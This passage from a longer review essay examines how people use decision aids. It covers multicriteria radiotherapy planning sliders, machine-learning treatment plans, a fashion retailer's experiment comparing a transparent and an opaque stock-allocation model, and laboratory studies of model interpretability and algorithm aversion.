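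The older method and the sliders can lead to the same plan, but the user controls different things. In the older method, the user sets weights and sees their effect only after another calculation. With a radiotherapy slider, the user adjusts the dose to one organ within a marked range that the computed plans can achieve. NASA's sliders ran from "min" to "max", and pilots had to request a new ranking to see what a change did.

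The physicians in Müller and colleagues' experiment enjoyed seeing the trade-offs as they happened. One remarked "that was a good deal" while moving a slider. Some specialties still work by changing weights and rerunning the optimization. *A parallel algorithm for generating Pareto‐optimal radiosurgery treatment plans* (da Silva, Hernández Escobar and colleagues, 2026) aims to compute hundreds of plans for focused radiation treatment fast enough for planners to use sliders while the patient waits.

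### Planning time and blind comparisons

Craft, Hong and colleagues (2011), in *Improved planning time and plan quality through multicriteria optimization for intensity-modulated radiotherapy*, planned treatment for ten patients twice, once with multicriteria optimisation and once with the standard method. Five patients had glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and five had advanced pancreatic cancer. Planning took an average of 12 minutes with multicriteria optimisation and 135 minutes with the standard method. Physicians spent more time on each case with multicriteria optimisation, 8.6 minutes compared with 4.8. When they later compared the two plans without knowing which was which, they preferred the multicriteria plan in all ten cases.

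Later studies also found large time savings, though smaller in proportion. In *Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners to efficiently produce high quality treatment* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015), novice planners used the method for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. They took about 43 minutes per plan, compared with about 205 minutes of hands-on work for conventional planning. *Multicriteria optimization achieves superior normal tissue sparing in volumetric modulated arc therapy*, a 2024 study of stomach cancer, reported median times of 37 minutes with the method and 91 minutes with conventional planning.

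The evidence on plan quality is less consistent. In *Maximizing dosimetric benefits of IMRT in the treatment of localized prostate cancer* (2013), two physicians who did not know the source of the plans rated all nine multicriteria plans above the clinical ones. But the clinical plans came from a different software package, so the sliders may not account for all of the difference. The two oncologists who rated Kierkels and colleagues' plans found no significant difference between them and the conventional ones. That is a good result for novices, since it suggests that the method made up for some of their missing experience. In the stomach cancer study, the multicriteria plans delivered a less uniform dose to the tumour.

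### Who should move the sliders?

Müller and colleagues tested the argument that physicians should make the trade-off. They studied 12 patients with brain tumours and ten who had had prostate surgery, all already treated with plans that dosimetrists had made using the same kind of sliders. The patients' physicians made new plans without seeing the old ones, moving an average of 15 sliders for the brain and nine for the prostate.

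The physicians chose different compromises. For the prostate patients, they spared more of the rectum and bladder from high doses and covered slightly less of the target area. For the brain patients, they accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem and tended to give higher doses to the tumour. In one case, a physician prioritised covering the tumour over a supposedly firm limit on the brainstem dose, which dosimetrists would usually have respected.

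Two weeks later, the physicians compared their own plans with the dosimetrists' plans, again without labels. A second physician, who had not made any of the plans, also judged the prostate cases.

| Cases in which the judge preferred | Physician's plan | Dosimetrist's plan | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, physician who made the plan | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Prostate, physician who made the plan | 2 | 6 | 2 |
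| Prostate, second physician | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Physicians thus tended to prefer the dosimetrist's compromise to their own, although the difference was not statistically significant. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the dosimetrists' experience and their close work with the physicians. The physicians were also new to the sliders. Their average time on a prostate case fell from 13 minutes in the first half of the cases to 7 in the second, which is about as long as an ordinary review takes. The result still weakens the idea that people who see the trade-offs will choose the plan they later find best. All the plans were acceptable, and in one brain case the physician wanted the average of the two plans.

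Planners still differ when they use sliders. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* (2018) warns that a "manual selection bias" remains, because people manage the same trade-offs differently. Some of this variation is legitimate, since physicians differ in how they weigh side effects, as do patients, but some is noise. *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)* (Howard, Meara and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which oncologists' ratings of such plans varied even when the same person rated them again.

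### The dose on screen and the dose delivered

The blend on the screen usually consists of ideal beams whose intensity can vary freely. The machine approximates them by sliding metal leaves in and out of the beam to form a series of shapes. Blending plans that already consist of such shapes would avoid this step, but the machine would have to deliver the shapes of every plan in the blend. Ten plans of 40 shapes each could require 400 shapes, which would make the treatment too long. *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria step and shoot IMRT treatment planning* (2012) proposes letting only a few plans contribute to the blend at any time to limit the number of shapes.

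The difference between the two doses was once a serious problem for treatments in which the machine rotates around the patient. *Volumetric‐modulated arc therapy using multicriteria optimization for body and extremity sarcoma* (2016) calls it "often unacceptably large" in early use of RayStation, another commercial system. The difference was smaller in Howard and colleagues' more recent ten cases of throat cancer, where conversion changed average organ doses by at most 0.7 Gy and maximum doses by at most 1.8 Gy. Even so, the change pushed one patient's spinal canal over its dose limit, and the planner had to start again.

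*Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Wong, Leung and colleagues, 2024) compared the two systems on 25 patients. In Eclipse, converting the on-screen plan to a deliverable one lowered the near-minimum dose to the target by 0.9% and the median dose to the rectum by 2.5%. In RayStation, the target dose rose by 3.6% and the rectum dose fell by 2.0%, so the delivered plan was better than the one on screen. For one patient, RayStation's on-screen target doses ran from 70.6 to 73.9 Gy against a prescription of 76, and some looked too low to use. After conversion they ran from 72.2 to 75.2 Gy, which Wong and colleagues considered acceptable. Even this favourable error could have misled a physician into giving up some protection of the rectum to fix a shortfall that the final plan did not have.

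Howard and colleagues found a less obvious fault when they had Eclipse compute its set of plans for one patient ten times with identical settings. The sliders could reach the dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles in only seven of the runs. They suspect that the algorithm's random element is responsible. The end of a slider is supposed to show what is possible for the patient, so that planners don't spend hours chasing an impossible goal. In the other three runs, a planner would have wrongly concluded that the dose limit was out of reach and might have accepted a plan that was worse for the patient's swallowing.

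### One finished plan

Other software produces a single plan, without sliders. Craft describes one way to do this, ranking the goals beforehand. The software might first maximise the chance of controlling the tumour while keeping the spinal cord below 45 Gy. If the best achievable chance is 98%, it then finds the lowest lung dose that keeps the chance at 97% or more, and continues down the list. Clinics that favour this approach argue that fixed rules make plans consistent. Those that favour sliders reply that patients differ in anatomy and medical history, so the physician should look at the options for each patient. Craft suggests that clinics keep both approaches and choose between them by type of cancer.

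In *Toward Fully Automated Multicriterial Plan Generation* (2013), an early study of 20 patients with head and neck cancer, the automatic plan was chosen over the dosimetrist's in 97% of cases.

A team led by Chris McIntosh and Tom Purdie at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto used machine learning instead of ranked goals, training software on the plans of 99 earlier prostate patients. For a new patient, the software finds the most similar earlier patients and infers a suitable treatment. The researchers tested it on 100 patients. UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an announcement from the hospital's parent network, reports that physicians compared each automatic plan with a human planner's without knowing which was which. They judged 89% of the automatic plans acceptable and preferred them in 72% of the comparisons. The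 process took 47 hours, down from 118.

That 72% is an average across two groups of patients. Half had already finished treatment, so the choice had no consequences, and physicians chose the automatic plan for 83% of them. The other half were about to begin treatment and would receive whichever plan the physician chose, and physicians chose the automatic plan for 61% of them. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, gives p = 0.02 for the difference and reports that the researchers could not fully explain it.

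Physicians did not know where the plans came from, so reluctance to use AI is an unlikely cause unless they could recognise its plans. In an interview for *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (Borfitz, 2021), Purdie suggested that when two plans were of similar quality, physicians returned to the kind they had used before. They may have done so out of caution or habit, and we cannot tell from their choices alone whether patients would have done better with the rejected plans. With about 50 patients, 61% is not reliably different from an even split. The safest reading is that physicians found the two kinds of plan about equally good once a patient's treatment depended on the choice.

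A later trial at the same hospital fits that reading. In *A Prospective Study of Machine Learning-Assisted Radiotherapy Planning*, Tsang, Tsui and colleagues (2024) offered oncologists one automatic plan and one or two manual plans for each of 61 patients with brain tumours. The automatic plans made up 34.5% of the total, and oncologists chose them for 36.1% of patients, about as often as chance would predict. The automatic plans took about 46 minutes less to prepare and delivered about 1 Gy less to healthy brain tissue on average. When oncologists tried to identify the automatic plan, they were right about half the time, which was above chance but not significantly so.

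By the time of the 2021 announcement, the hospital was using automatic plans for most of its prostate patients. The software took about six months to build, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years. McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from the company that sells RayStation. Other centres have brought automatic planning into routine use in their own ways. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Automated clinical-criteria-driven optimal planning*, report on more than 6,000 patients.

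In most recent comparisons, automatic plans were rated as good as or better than manual ones. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), three doctors reviewed plans for 20 patients and rated the automatic plan superior in 45 of 60 reviews. Such ratings depend on the reviewer. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer* (2025), two oncologists found all 16 automatic plans acceptable, but one preferred them to the manual plans in ten cases and the other in six.

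### What sliders add to a good automatic plan

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Development and clinical deployment of an automated planning tool* that hospitals have been slow to adopt the sliders because computing, exploring and converting the plans takes so much work. Their own tool, built in RayStation, computes the set of plans but weights every goal equally instead of using sliders. It then corrects the loss of quality caused by converting the resulting plan. A prostate plan takes about ten minutes.

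Four dosimetrists scored the tool's plans for ten earlier patients. Of the 40 scores, ten meant "use as is", 23 meant that the plan was acceptable but needed changes to suit the physician's preferences, and seven meant that it needed more work. The dosimetrists disagreed with each other, and while one would have used four of the ten plans unchanged, another would have used none. Plans made with equal emphasis were evidently sound but seldom quite what a particular physician wanted. In a later trial with 41 patients awaiting treatment, dosimetrists needed a median of ten minutes to refine a plan.

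Sliders may not suit all the changes requested with those 23 scores, because some concerned a hot spot near the rectum or bladder. Müller and colleagues found that one slider per organ is clumsy for moving a hot spot, because it affects the dose to the whole organ. A planner may do better to mark the hot spot and rerun the calculation.

Howard and colleagues came closest to measuring what sliders add, because they started from plans that planners had made with an automatic tool and sometimes adjusted. With the sliders, the average dose fell by 2.0 Gy to the upper swallowing muscles, 3.4 Gy to the lower ones and 3.9 Gy to the larynx. But the tumour dose became less uniform, and three of the ten plans fell slightly short of the target for the lower-dose area around the tumour, which all ten original plans had met. In a trial that Howard and colleagues cite, much larger dose cuts to the same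 muscles, of 7.5 and 21.4 Gy, improved patients' swallowing scores by 7.2 points, less than the ten points the trial had aimed for. A cut of 2 or 3 Gy may therefore make little difference to an average patient. No oncologist reviewed the new plans to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

A 2026 study of proton therapy for throat cancer, *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use*, reached a similar result with ordinary manual adjustment. The refined plans met every goal for more patients than the automatic plans did, but the predicted risk of complications fell by probably too little to matter clinically.

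These are averages, and the gain in Howard and colleagues' study varied widely from patient to patient. Computing and exploring the plans took them about 40 minutes per case, which they considered too long to do for every patient, so they suggested using sliders only for complex cases, such as patients who need radiation a second time. Automatic tools can also fail where a compromise matters most. The brain software in Toronto, for example, could not deliberately lower the dose to just the part of a 60 Gy target that overlaps the optic nerves. Someone has to decide how much of the tumour to underdose to protect the patient's sight, and sliders would at least show how each choice changes the dose to the tumour and the nerves. Howard and colleagues add that patients could take part in that decision, although none did in these studies.

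Müller and colleagues would combine the two methods, starting from an automatic plan and using a few sliders for the final adjustment. This would suit physicians who, like those in Toronto, lean towards the familiar plan when it will be used to treat a patient. They could move the automatic plan towards the familiar one and see which organ would receive more radiation as a result. Testing the idea would require a version of the Toronto trial in which some physicians can adjust the automatic plan before choosing and others can only accept or reject it.

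## A visible and a hidden model for sending stock to shops

Retailers can judge operators' decisions by their results, which was not possible in most of the studies of pilots and physicians. A shop that receives too few handbags sells out within days, and this appears in its sales records, whereas it can take years to learn whether a radiotherapy plan was a good compromise.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, ran a field experiment at a large fashion company. Brown's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies it as Tapestry, whose brands at the time were Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. Employees called allocators decided how much stock to send to each shop, with advice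 from one of two algorithms. They could understand how one algorithm worked but not the other. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more advice from the algorithm they could not understand, and the results in the shops were better.

### What an allocator decides

Luca Vendraminelli, one of the four researchers on the Tapestry experiment, later helped study the same job at a New York fashion company given the pseudonym Weave. According to *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024), Weave sent about 5,000 products a week to about 180 shops in North America. If every shop carried every product, allocators would have to set 900,000 quantities a week, so they can think hard about only a small share of them.

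A shop that gets too much stock is left with goods that may go out of fashion, and one that gets too little loses sales. The two mistakes rarely cost the same. Suppose a bag costs the company $100, sells for $250, and fetches $80 in a clearance sale. Each missed sale then loses $150 of profit, and each surplus bag loses $20. With these invented prices, the company should send enough bags to meet demand in about 88% of weeks (150 ÷ 170), a quantity well above average weekly sales. The right quantity to ship is therefore different from a good sales forecast, and an allocator who adds a few bags to the forecast may be right.

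### Two ways to produce a number

The visible model was a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales. Brown does not give its weights. If they were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, from the oldest week to the latest, a shop that sold 10, 12 and then 20 bags would get a recommendation of 2 + 3.6 + 10 = 15.6, or 16 bags. Anyone who knows the rule can check that with a calculator and see that the latest week accounts for most of the total.

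The hidden model used machine learning to find patterns in 16 weeks of sales and in information such as promotions and holidays, instead of following a written rule. "Hidden" here means that allocators could not trace how the model turned these inputs into a number.

Half of the allocation decisions came with advice from the visible model and half with advice from the hidden one. Allocators could change the quantity either model recommended, but they could not adjust weights in either. Both models produced recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' initial judgement, so allocators had a reason to object to either.

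### Accepting more of what they could not follow

DeStefano and colleagues report that when allocators perceived high uncertainty, the hidden model was associated with higher acceptance and better performance. Brown reports that where the two models performed similarly, allocators who overruled the visible one caused more frequent stockouts and lower sales and revenue. Brown does not give the size of these effects.

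Brown writes that allocators trusted the hidden model more overall, but DeStefano and colleagues limit their claim to decisions that allocators perceived as highly uncertain. Their summary of the findings does not cover easier decisions, such as restocking a black wallet that sells four a week. It also concerns acceptance rather than trust, and an allocator may accept a number without trusting it, simply because they see nothing specific to dispute.

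The finding contradicts the expectation that people follow a model more readily when they understand it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, by contrast, people who saw an AI's reasoning agreed with the AI more. The results may differ because a written argument gives people reasons to agree, while a three-week average is so simple that an experienced allocator can think of several things it leaves out.

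### Overconfident troubleshooting

To explain the result, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two algorithm developers. They concluded that allocators were rejecting the visible model's advice because they overestimated their own understanding of complex processes. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting.

Brown describes allocators making up narratives that linked the model's inputs to its output. With the invented figures above, it might go like this.

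1. The model recommends 16 bags, and the allocator had expected about 12.
2. The allocator looks for the cause and finds the 20 bags sold last week.
3. The allocator remembers a local festival that weekend and decides that it sold eight extra bags.
4. With 12 in place of 20, the average comes to 11.6, so the allocator sends 12.
5. The shop could have sold 17. It runs out of bags and loses five sales, whereas the model's 16 would have lost one.

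The mistake is in step 3, where the allocator had no evidence that the festival caused eight bag sales, or any. The festival may have been real, and the arithmetic in step 4 is correct. The allocator could use the formula to identify the number responsible, but not to learn why customers had bought the bags.

Allocators might have been just as surprised by the hidden model's recommendation of 16, but they could not point to one week's sales figure and correct it.

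*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a similar fault. It reports a field experiment on explanations that list the features behind a prediction. People read such a list as an account of causes, and their earlier beliefs about those causes influence their decisions.

In the two-vehicle experiments, participants who suspected a mistake could check the map to see whether it was raining, whereas allocators had to rely on memory and plausible explanations. Sales figures arrive later, but they are hard to learn from because a shop may sell 17 bags instead of 12 for reasons nobody ever discovers.

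Some troubleshooting is sound, however. If a shop receives eight bags every Monday and sells out every Wednesday, its recorded sales are 8, 8 and 8, and the average will keep recommending eight unless the software corrects for stockouts. An allocator who knows the rule can spot this and send 14. The visible model also left out promotions and holidays, and adjusting for a large sale the week before is an obvious improvement. The allocators' changes made results worse on average, which is evidence that they were overconfident, but some of those changes may still have been good.

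### Reassurance from colleagues

The interviews suggested a second reason for the difference. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the hidden model. People in ambiguous situations tend to follow others who seem to know more, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. An allocator unsure how a new handbag would sell could not check the model's number, but could reason that people with the same experience had tried the model and found it sensible.

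According to Brown, the researchers thought that the effect came from combining peer involvement with a model that allocators could not examine. Colleagues' approval may make little difference when allocators feel able to judge the model themselves.

The Weave study suggests how such involvement comes about. Between 2020 and 2022, a team of AI developers there built a tool to help allocators distribute stock. The developers had no authority to order allocators or anyone else to help. They began with the head of supply chain, found out who made the decisions, and then kept returning to the same group. The allocators were clearly responsible for distributing stock, did little else, and all worked in much the same way. The tool was popular, and the company rolled it out widely.

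The same developers tried the same methods on a tool for planning shop staffing, but failed. Store managers cared mainly about sales. Scheduling was one of their many tasks, and they did it in different ways. The developers got conflicting answers and went back and forth between groups until, after long experimentation, senior management told them to stop. Asking experts therefore works best when they form a recognisable group, and their approval can reassure an operator only if such a group exists.

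Peer involvement may also improve a tool, since allocators can tell developers about things that sales data leave out. If so, accepting the tool because colleagues helped to build it is partly a sensible judgement about its quality. But colleagues approve the model as a whole, which does not help an allocator decide whether this week's recommendation of 16 bags is a mistake. In signal detection terms, their approval should shift an operator's bias towards accepting advice without changing sensitivity, the ability to tell good advice from bad.

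### Were the two models equally good?

DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly, and the argument depends on this. Suppose, with invented figures, that shops sold 98 bags with the hidden model and 92 with the visible one. If shops would have sold 98 with either model's advice followed exactly, the allocators' changes to the visible model's advice reduced sales by six bags. If they would have sold only 92 with the visible model's advice followed exactly, the changes did not reduce sales and the hidden model was better.

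There is some reason to suspect the second. The hidden model had five times as many weeks of sales data, as well as data on promotions and holidays, and it would be surprising if this made no difference in the weeks around Christmas. Two models can also be equally accurate on average but go wrong in different weeks, so one can be much better at the decisions allocators find hard.

Accuracy is hard to measure here. If a shop receives 12 bags and sells all 12, nobody knows whether it could have sold 13 or 30. A model that recommends too little can look accurate, because the shop can't sell what it doesn't have. The cleanest check would be a third set of decisions in which the company shipped the recommended quantities unchanged. That would show how each model performs alone, and comparing those results with the allocators' would show how much their changes helped or hurt.

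The models also differed in more than visibility.

| | Visible model | Hidden model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 3 weeks of sales | 16 weeks of sales, promotions, holidays |
| Method | A fixed rule | Patterns found by machine learning |
| Allocators could trace the number | Yes | No |
| Brown reports that colleagues helped build it | No | Yes |

Any of the differences in the table could have raised acceptance. For example, the hidden model's recommendations might have been closer to what allocators wanted because the model, like the allocators, took account of holidays. Both models' recommendations conflicted with the allocators' judgement, but an allocator who wanted 12 bags will accept a recommendation of 13 more easily than one of 20.

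An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same machine-learning model and telling only some people how it works, or telling only some that colleagues had tested it. The Tapestry experiment varied all the factors in the table at once. It also did not test the two mechanisms, which DeStefano and colleagues drew from interviews after seeing a result that puzzled them.

### Ten decision-makers

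The experiment could include a very large number of decisions, but few people made them. Ten of the interviewees were decision-makers. Choices by the same person resemble each other because, for example, one allocator may distrust all software and another may be in a hurry all day.

Statisticians correct for similarity among one person's decisions by dividing the total number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of decisions per person and ρ measures how alike those decisions are. If ten allocators each make 1,000 decisions and ρ is a modest 0.05, the 10,000 decisions carry about as much information as 196 independent ones. This applies if each allocator used only one of the models. If each used both, the researchers could compare each person's decisions under the two models, which is much more reliable, but the finding would still describe ten or so people at one company.

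Brown says that half of the decisions went to each model, but not whether the company divided them by allocator, shop or product. This matters because shops draw on the same stock. If allocators using the visible model sent too many bags to their shops, fewer would remain for the others. The comparison would then exaggerate or hide the difference between the models, depending on which shops ran short.

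*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes an experiment that avoids most of this problem. Over eight working days, a company that sells to other businesses randomly chose which of more than 2,000 price quotes the salesperson would see a recommended price for. One customer's quote rarely affects another's, and each salesperson's quotes with a recommendation can be compared with their quotes without one.

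There has been enough time for someone to test the Tapestry finding more closely. MIT Sloan's list of publications by Katherine Kellogg, one of the four researchers behind it, has entries as late as July 2026 but still shows the study as a working paper from October 2022. Kellogg has since co-written work on professionals who try to check a language model's answers and get "persuasion bombed", as the title puts it. Unlike a moving average, a language model can respond to a user's challenges.

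### If the hidden model were often wrong

When operators accept nearly everything, their results depend on how good the advice is. In a hypothetical example, one group of allocators accepts 90% of the hidden model's advice, good or bad. Another group questions the visible model and accepts 70% of its good advice and 50% of its bad advice.

| Mistakes in 100 decisions | Hidden model | Visible model |
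|---|---|---|
| 80 recommendations right | 26 | 34 |
| 67 recommendations right | 37 | 37 |
| 50 recommendations right | 50 | 40 |

The hidden model gives better results when more than two-thirds of the recommendations are right. Below that, the allocators who question the advice do better, although they are poor at telling good advice from bad. The table is calculated as if anyone who rejects bad advice then chooses well. If half of those choices are also bad, the two groups tie when half of the recommendations are right, instead of two-thirds.

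Tapestry's models were presumably good enough to be above such a threshold. The finding that people did better with a model they could not question should therefore not carry over to a weak model, or to a good one after something has changed. If the hidden model began to recommend 30% too much for every shop, few allocators would notice. They would notice an obvious error such as 400 handbags for a small shop with either model.

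Seeing a model's working does not guarantee that people will catch its errors either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues found in the laboratory that people shown a clear model were less able to correct its sizable mistakes (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*).

### When overriding the advice pays

Other retailers have measured what happens when staff overrule software, with mixed results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a planning aid, on the theory that they had information the aid lacked. Overall, their overrides significantly reduced profitability.

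The results behind the average differed between products. The merchants did better than the aid for products in the growth stage, when sales were rising, and worse for mature and declining products.

This seems at odds with the Tapestry result. Sales of a product that is taking off are hard to predict, so uncertainty is probably high, yet here people added value. The difference may be whether they knew something relevant that the model didn't. A merchant may have heard from garages that a certain part is starting to fail in a popular car. An allocator facing a new handbag may know no more than the model, and uncertainty then gives them a reason to intervene but no information to improve the number.

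A weighted average of past sales is also a poor guide when a product is growing. Under the invented weights used earlier, sales of 10, 14 and 18 give a recommendation of 15.2, while the trend points to 22. A merchant who continues the trend beats the average. The average is just as far off when sales fall, since sales of 18, 14 and 10 give 12.8 while the trend points to 6. Yet merchants did worse than the aid on declining products. Perhaps the aid they used handled a decline well, or perhaps merchants find it hard to give up on a product that used to sell.

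Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, introduced a tool that recommended price cuts for clearance sales, which managers could adopt or override. IESE Insight, published by a Spanish business school, reports that managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot test raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. If managers chose whether to follow the advice, part of that gain may be due to which managers did so, or how easy their stock was to sell.

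In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied seven of Zara's clearance campaigns. They looked separately at whether managers departed from a recommended price and by how much, which is useful because changing a price by one euro is a much smaller departure than ignoring the tool. They describe users' lack of trust as a major obstacle for such tools because it leads to status quo bias, a preference for carrying on as before.

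Status quo bias and overconfident troubleshooting both lead people to reject good advice, but they need different remedies. A manager who keeps to familiar prices out of habit may change after seeing evidence that the aid's prices earn more. The physicians in Toronto who leaned towards familiar radiotherapy plans may have been in a similar position. An allocator with a detailed theory about last week's festival already has a reason to think this recommendation is an exception, and good average results don't show that the theory is wrong.

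Companies can also try to separate good overrides from bad ones before they take effect. In *Human-machine interactions in pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues analysed two large field experiments at a firm where people could intervene in an algorithm's prices. The interventions varied widely in quality and could reduce profits, especially those that the researchers had predicted would perform poorly. A company that can predict which interventions will do harm could let the promising ones through and ask for a second opinion on the rest, instead of allowing all or none.

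*Automating the B2B Salesperson* instead bases its advice on the operator's own judgement. The researchers fitted a pricing model to the salespeople's past decisions, a method called judgmental bootstrapping. The model then applied the same pricing knowledge consistently, without the variation that comes from tiredness or distraction. Fitting the model in effect estimated the salespeople's weights, so nobody had to set them with a slider. Ideally, the researchers write, the automated price would be the default and salespeople would handle the extreme cases.

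To decide what counts as an extreme case, allocators still have to know when their own information is better than the model's. A company could collect evidence on this by asking for a short reason with every override, such as "promotion last week", "sold out on Wednesday" or "local festival". After a few months, it could compare the sales that followed each reason with what the model had recommended. If overrides after a stockout were usually profitable, the developers should correct the model for stockouts. If overrides that cited a festival usually lost money, allocators could see those figures the next time they gave that reason.

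## Forecasts that people can inspect or correct

Laboratory experiments, unlike the Tapestry experiment, can isolate the effect of seeing a model's formula. Researchers give everyone the same forecasts and vary only how much of the model people see or what they may do with its output. Each forecast is a single number, such as a flat's selling price, that researchers can check against the true figure. Most participants are online workers or students who earn small sums, so the experiments are better evidence about cause and effect than about how dispatchers or pilots behave.

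### A price for every bathroom

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. They saw eight facts about each flat, such as its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Nearly all participants also saw a model's forecast of the price.

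The model was a weighted sum that started from a fixed figure and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version used only those two factors and the other used all eight, but the researchers tuned them to give the same rounded price for nearly every flat. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the price. In the first experiment, 252 of the 1,250 participants had no model.

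Participants who saw the weights of the two-factor model were the best at predicting its forecasts (p < 0.001). They were also slightly more confident in their model than people who had the eight-factor model with hidden weights, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they followed it no more closely (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped on ordinary flats, where people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

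The last two flats were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, as much as it would have added for another 700 square feet. A weighted sum values a third bathroom the same regardless of the number of bedrooms, though it is worth little to someone with only one. Analysts listen for the phrase "it depends" as a sign of this weakness. Participants with a model priced this flat higher than those without one, and those who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated forecast than those who couldn't (p = 0.003).

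| Experiment | People | What was new | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the large mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, to match the rest of the US | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every flat before they saw the model | No reliable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no reliable difference with it |

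In the first two experiments, when the researchers measured how far people moved from the forecast, the mistakes showed up clearly only on the three-bathroom flat. On the other unusual flat, which had a known selling price, people who saw the weights made larger errors than people who didn't.

The result is surprising because people who could see the weights had the cause of the mistake on their screens. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the flat, and they also suspect anchoring. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's forecast before they saw it, and their guess stayed in view while they set their own price. People who knew the weights correctly guessed a very high figure. People who didn't know them assumed that the model would account for the odd layout, so they guessed lower than the actual forecast and had a more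 sensible number in view.

The fourth experiment did not ask people for an initial guess, and visible weights still made their estimates worse, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation. A red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved people's estimates and removed the reliable difference between visible and hidden weights. This is consistent with visible weights distracting people, although nobody tracked where they were looking.

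The researchers could write the message because they had picked the odd flats. A planning aid would have to detect odd cases itself, perhaps by comparing each one with the data behind the model. That would catch a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom, but it would not have caught the traffic at Hanover, because nothing in the pilots' table looked odd. Asking operators for their own answer first doesn't require the software to detect anything, and several of the German pilots wanted to work that way.

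The number of visible factors also mattered. In a later analysis of the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's forecasts, deviated most from them on ordinary flats, and made the largest errors. Operators of a diversion aid with 15 factors would see nearly twice as many.

### What a rational user would have done

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues judged people by the errors in their estimates. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) instead judged people against how much they should have relied on the model, given what they already believed.

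Suppose someone thinks a flat has a 40% chance of selling within a month, and a model predicts that it will sell. The model is right 80% of the time, both for flats that sell within a month and for those that don't. If its errors are unrelated to the person's reasons, the person should raise their estimate to 0.32 ÷ (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. Someone who started at 10% should move only to about 31%, and should still predict that the flat won't sell in that time. If they switch to "it will sell", they have relied on the model too much, even if the flat sells the next day.

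Skirzynski and colleagues found that models people could understand sometimes led to over-reliance by their standard, and that the amount of over-reliance varied between models that seemed equally easy to understand. They conclude that making models transparent currently hinders appropriate reliance.

In a companion experiment reported in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model in two forms, a set of rules (such as "yes if A and B, or if C") and a score that added up points. The two always gave the same answer, but people relied more on the score and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers replaced the score's whole-number points with less tidy numbers, people behaved much as they did with the rules. Planning aids usually show a score, and designers round the weights to make them readable. This rounding may make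 the advice look simpler and more certain than it is.

Other researchers have found settings in which explanations do reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose strategically whether to engage with an explanation. If so, it matters how much work the explanation saves. People can spot a missing rain symbol on a graph at a glance, but checking a price against eight weights takes several multiplications, which a participant earning $2.50 for the whole task has little reason to do.

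### Permission to change the forecast

People often abandon a forecasting model after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this algorithm aversion. Most of their participants chose the algorithm over their own forecasts when they knew nothing about its record. Far fewer did so after seeing its results, even when they had seen it forecast more accurately than a person.

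The three researchers tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile ranks in a maths test from nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Before making 20 forecasts, most had to choose once between the model's forecasts and their own. Some could not change the model's forecasts if they chose it, while others could change them within a limit.

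| What people could change | Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory | Study 2, 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% chose the model | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 | – | 68% |
| Half of the forecasts, by any amount | 73% | – |

In both studies, people who could not change the model's forecasts made larger errors than each of the other groups (p < 0.01 in every comparison). They were no worse at forecasting, but fewer of them used the model, and people who relied on their own judgement made some very large errors.

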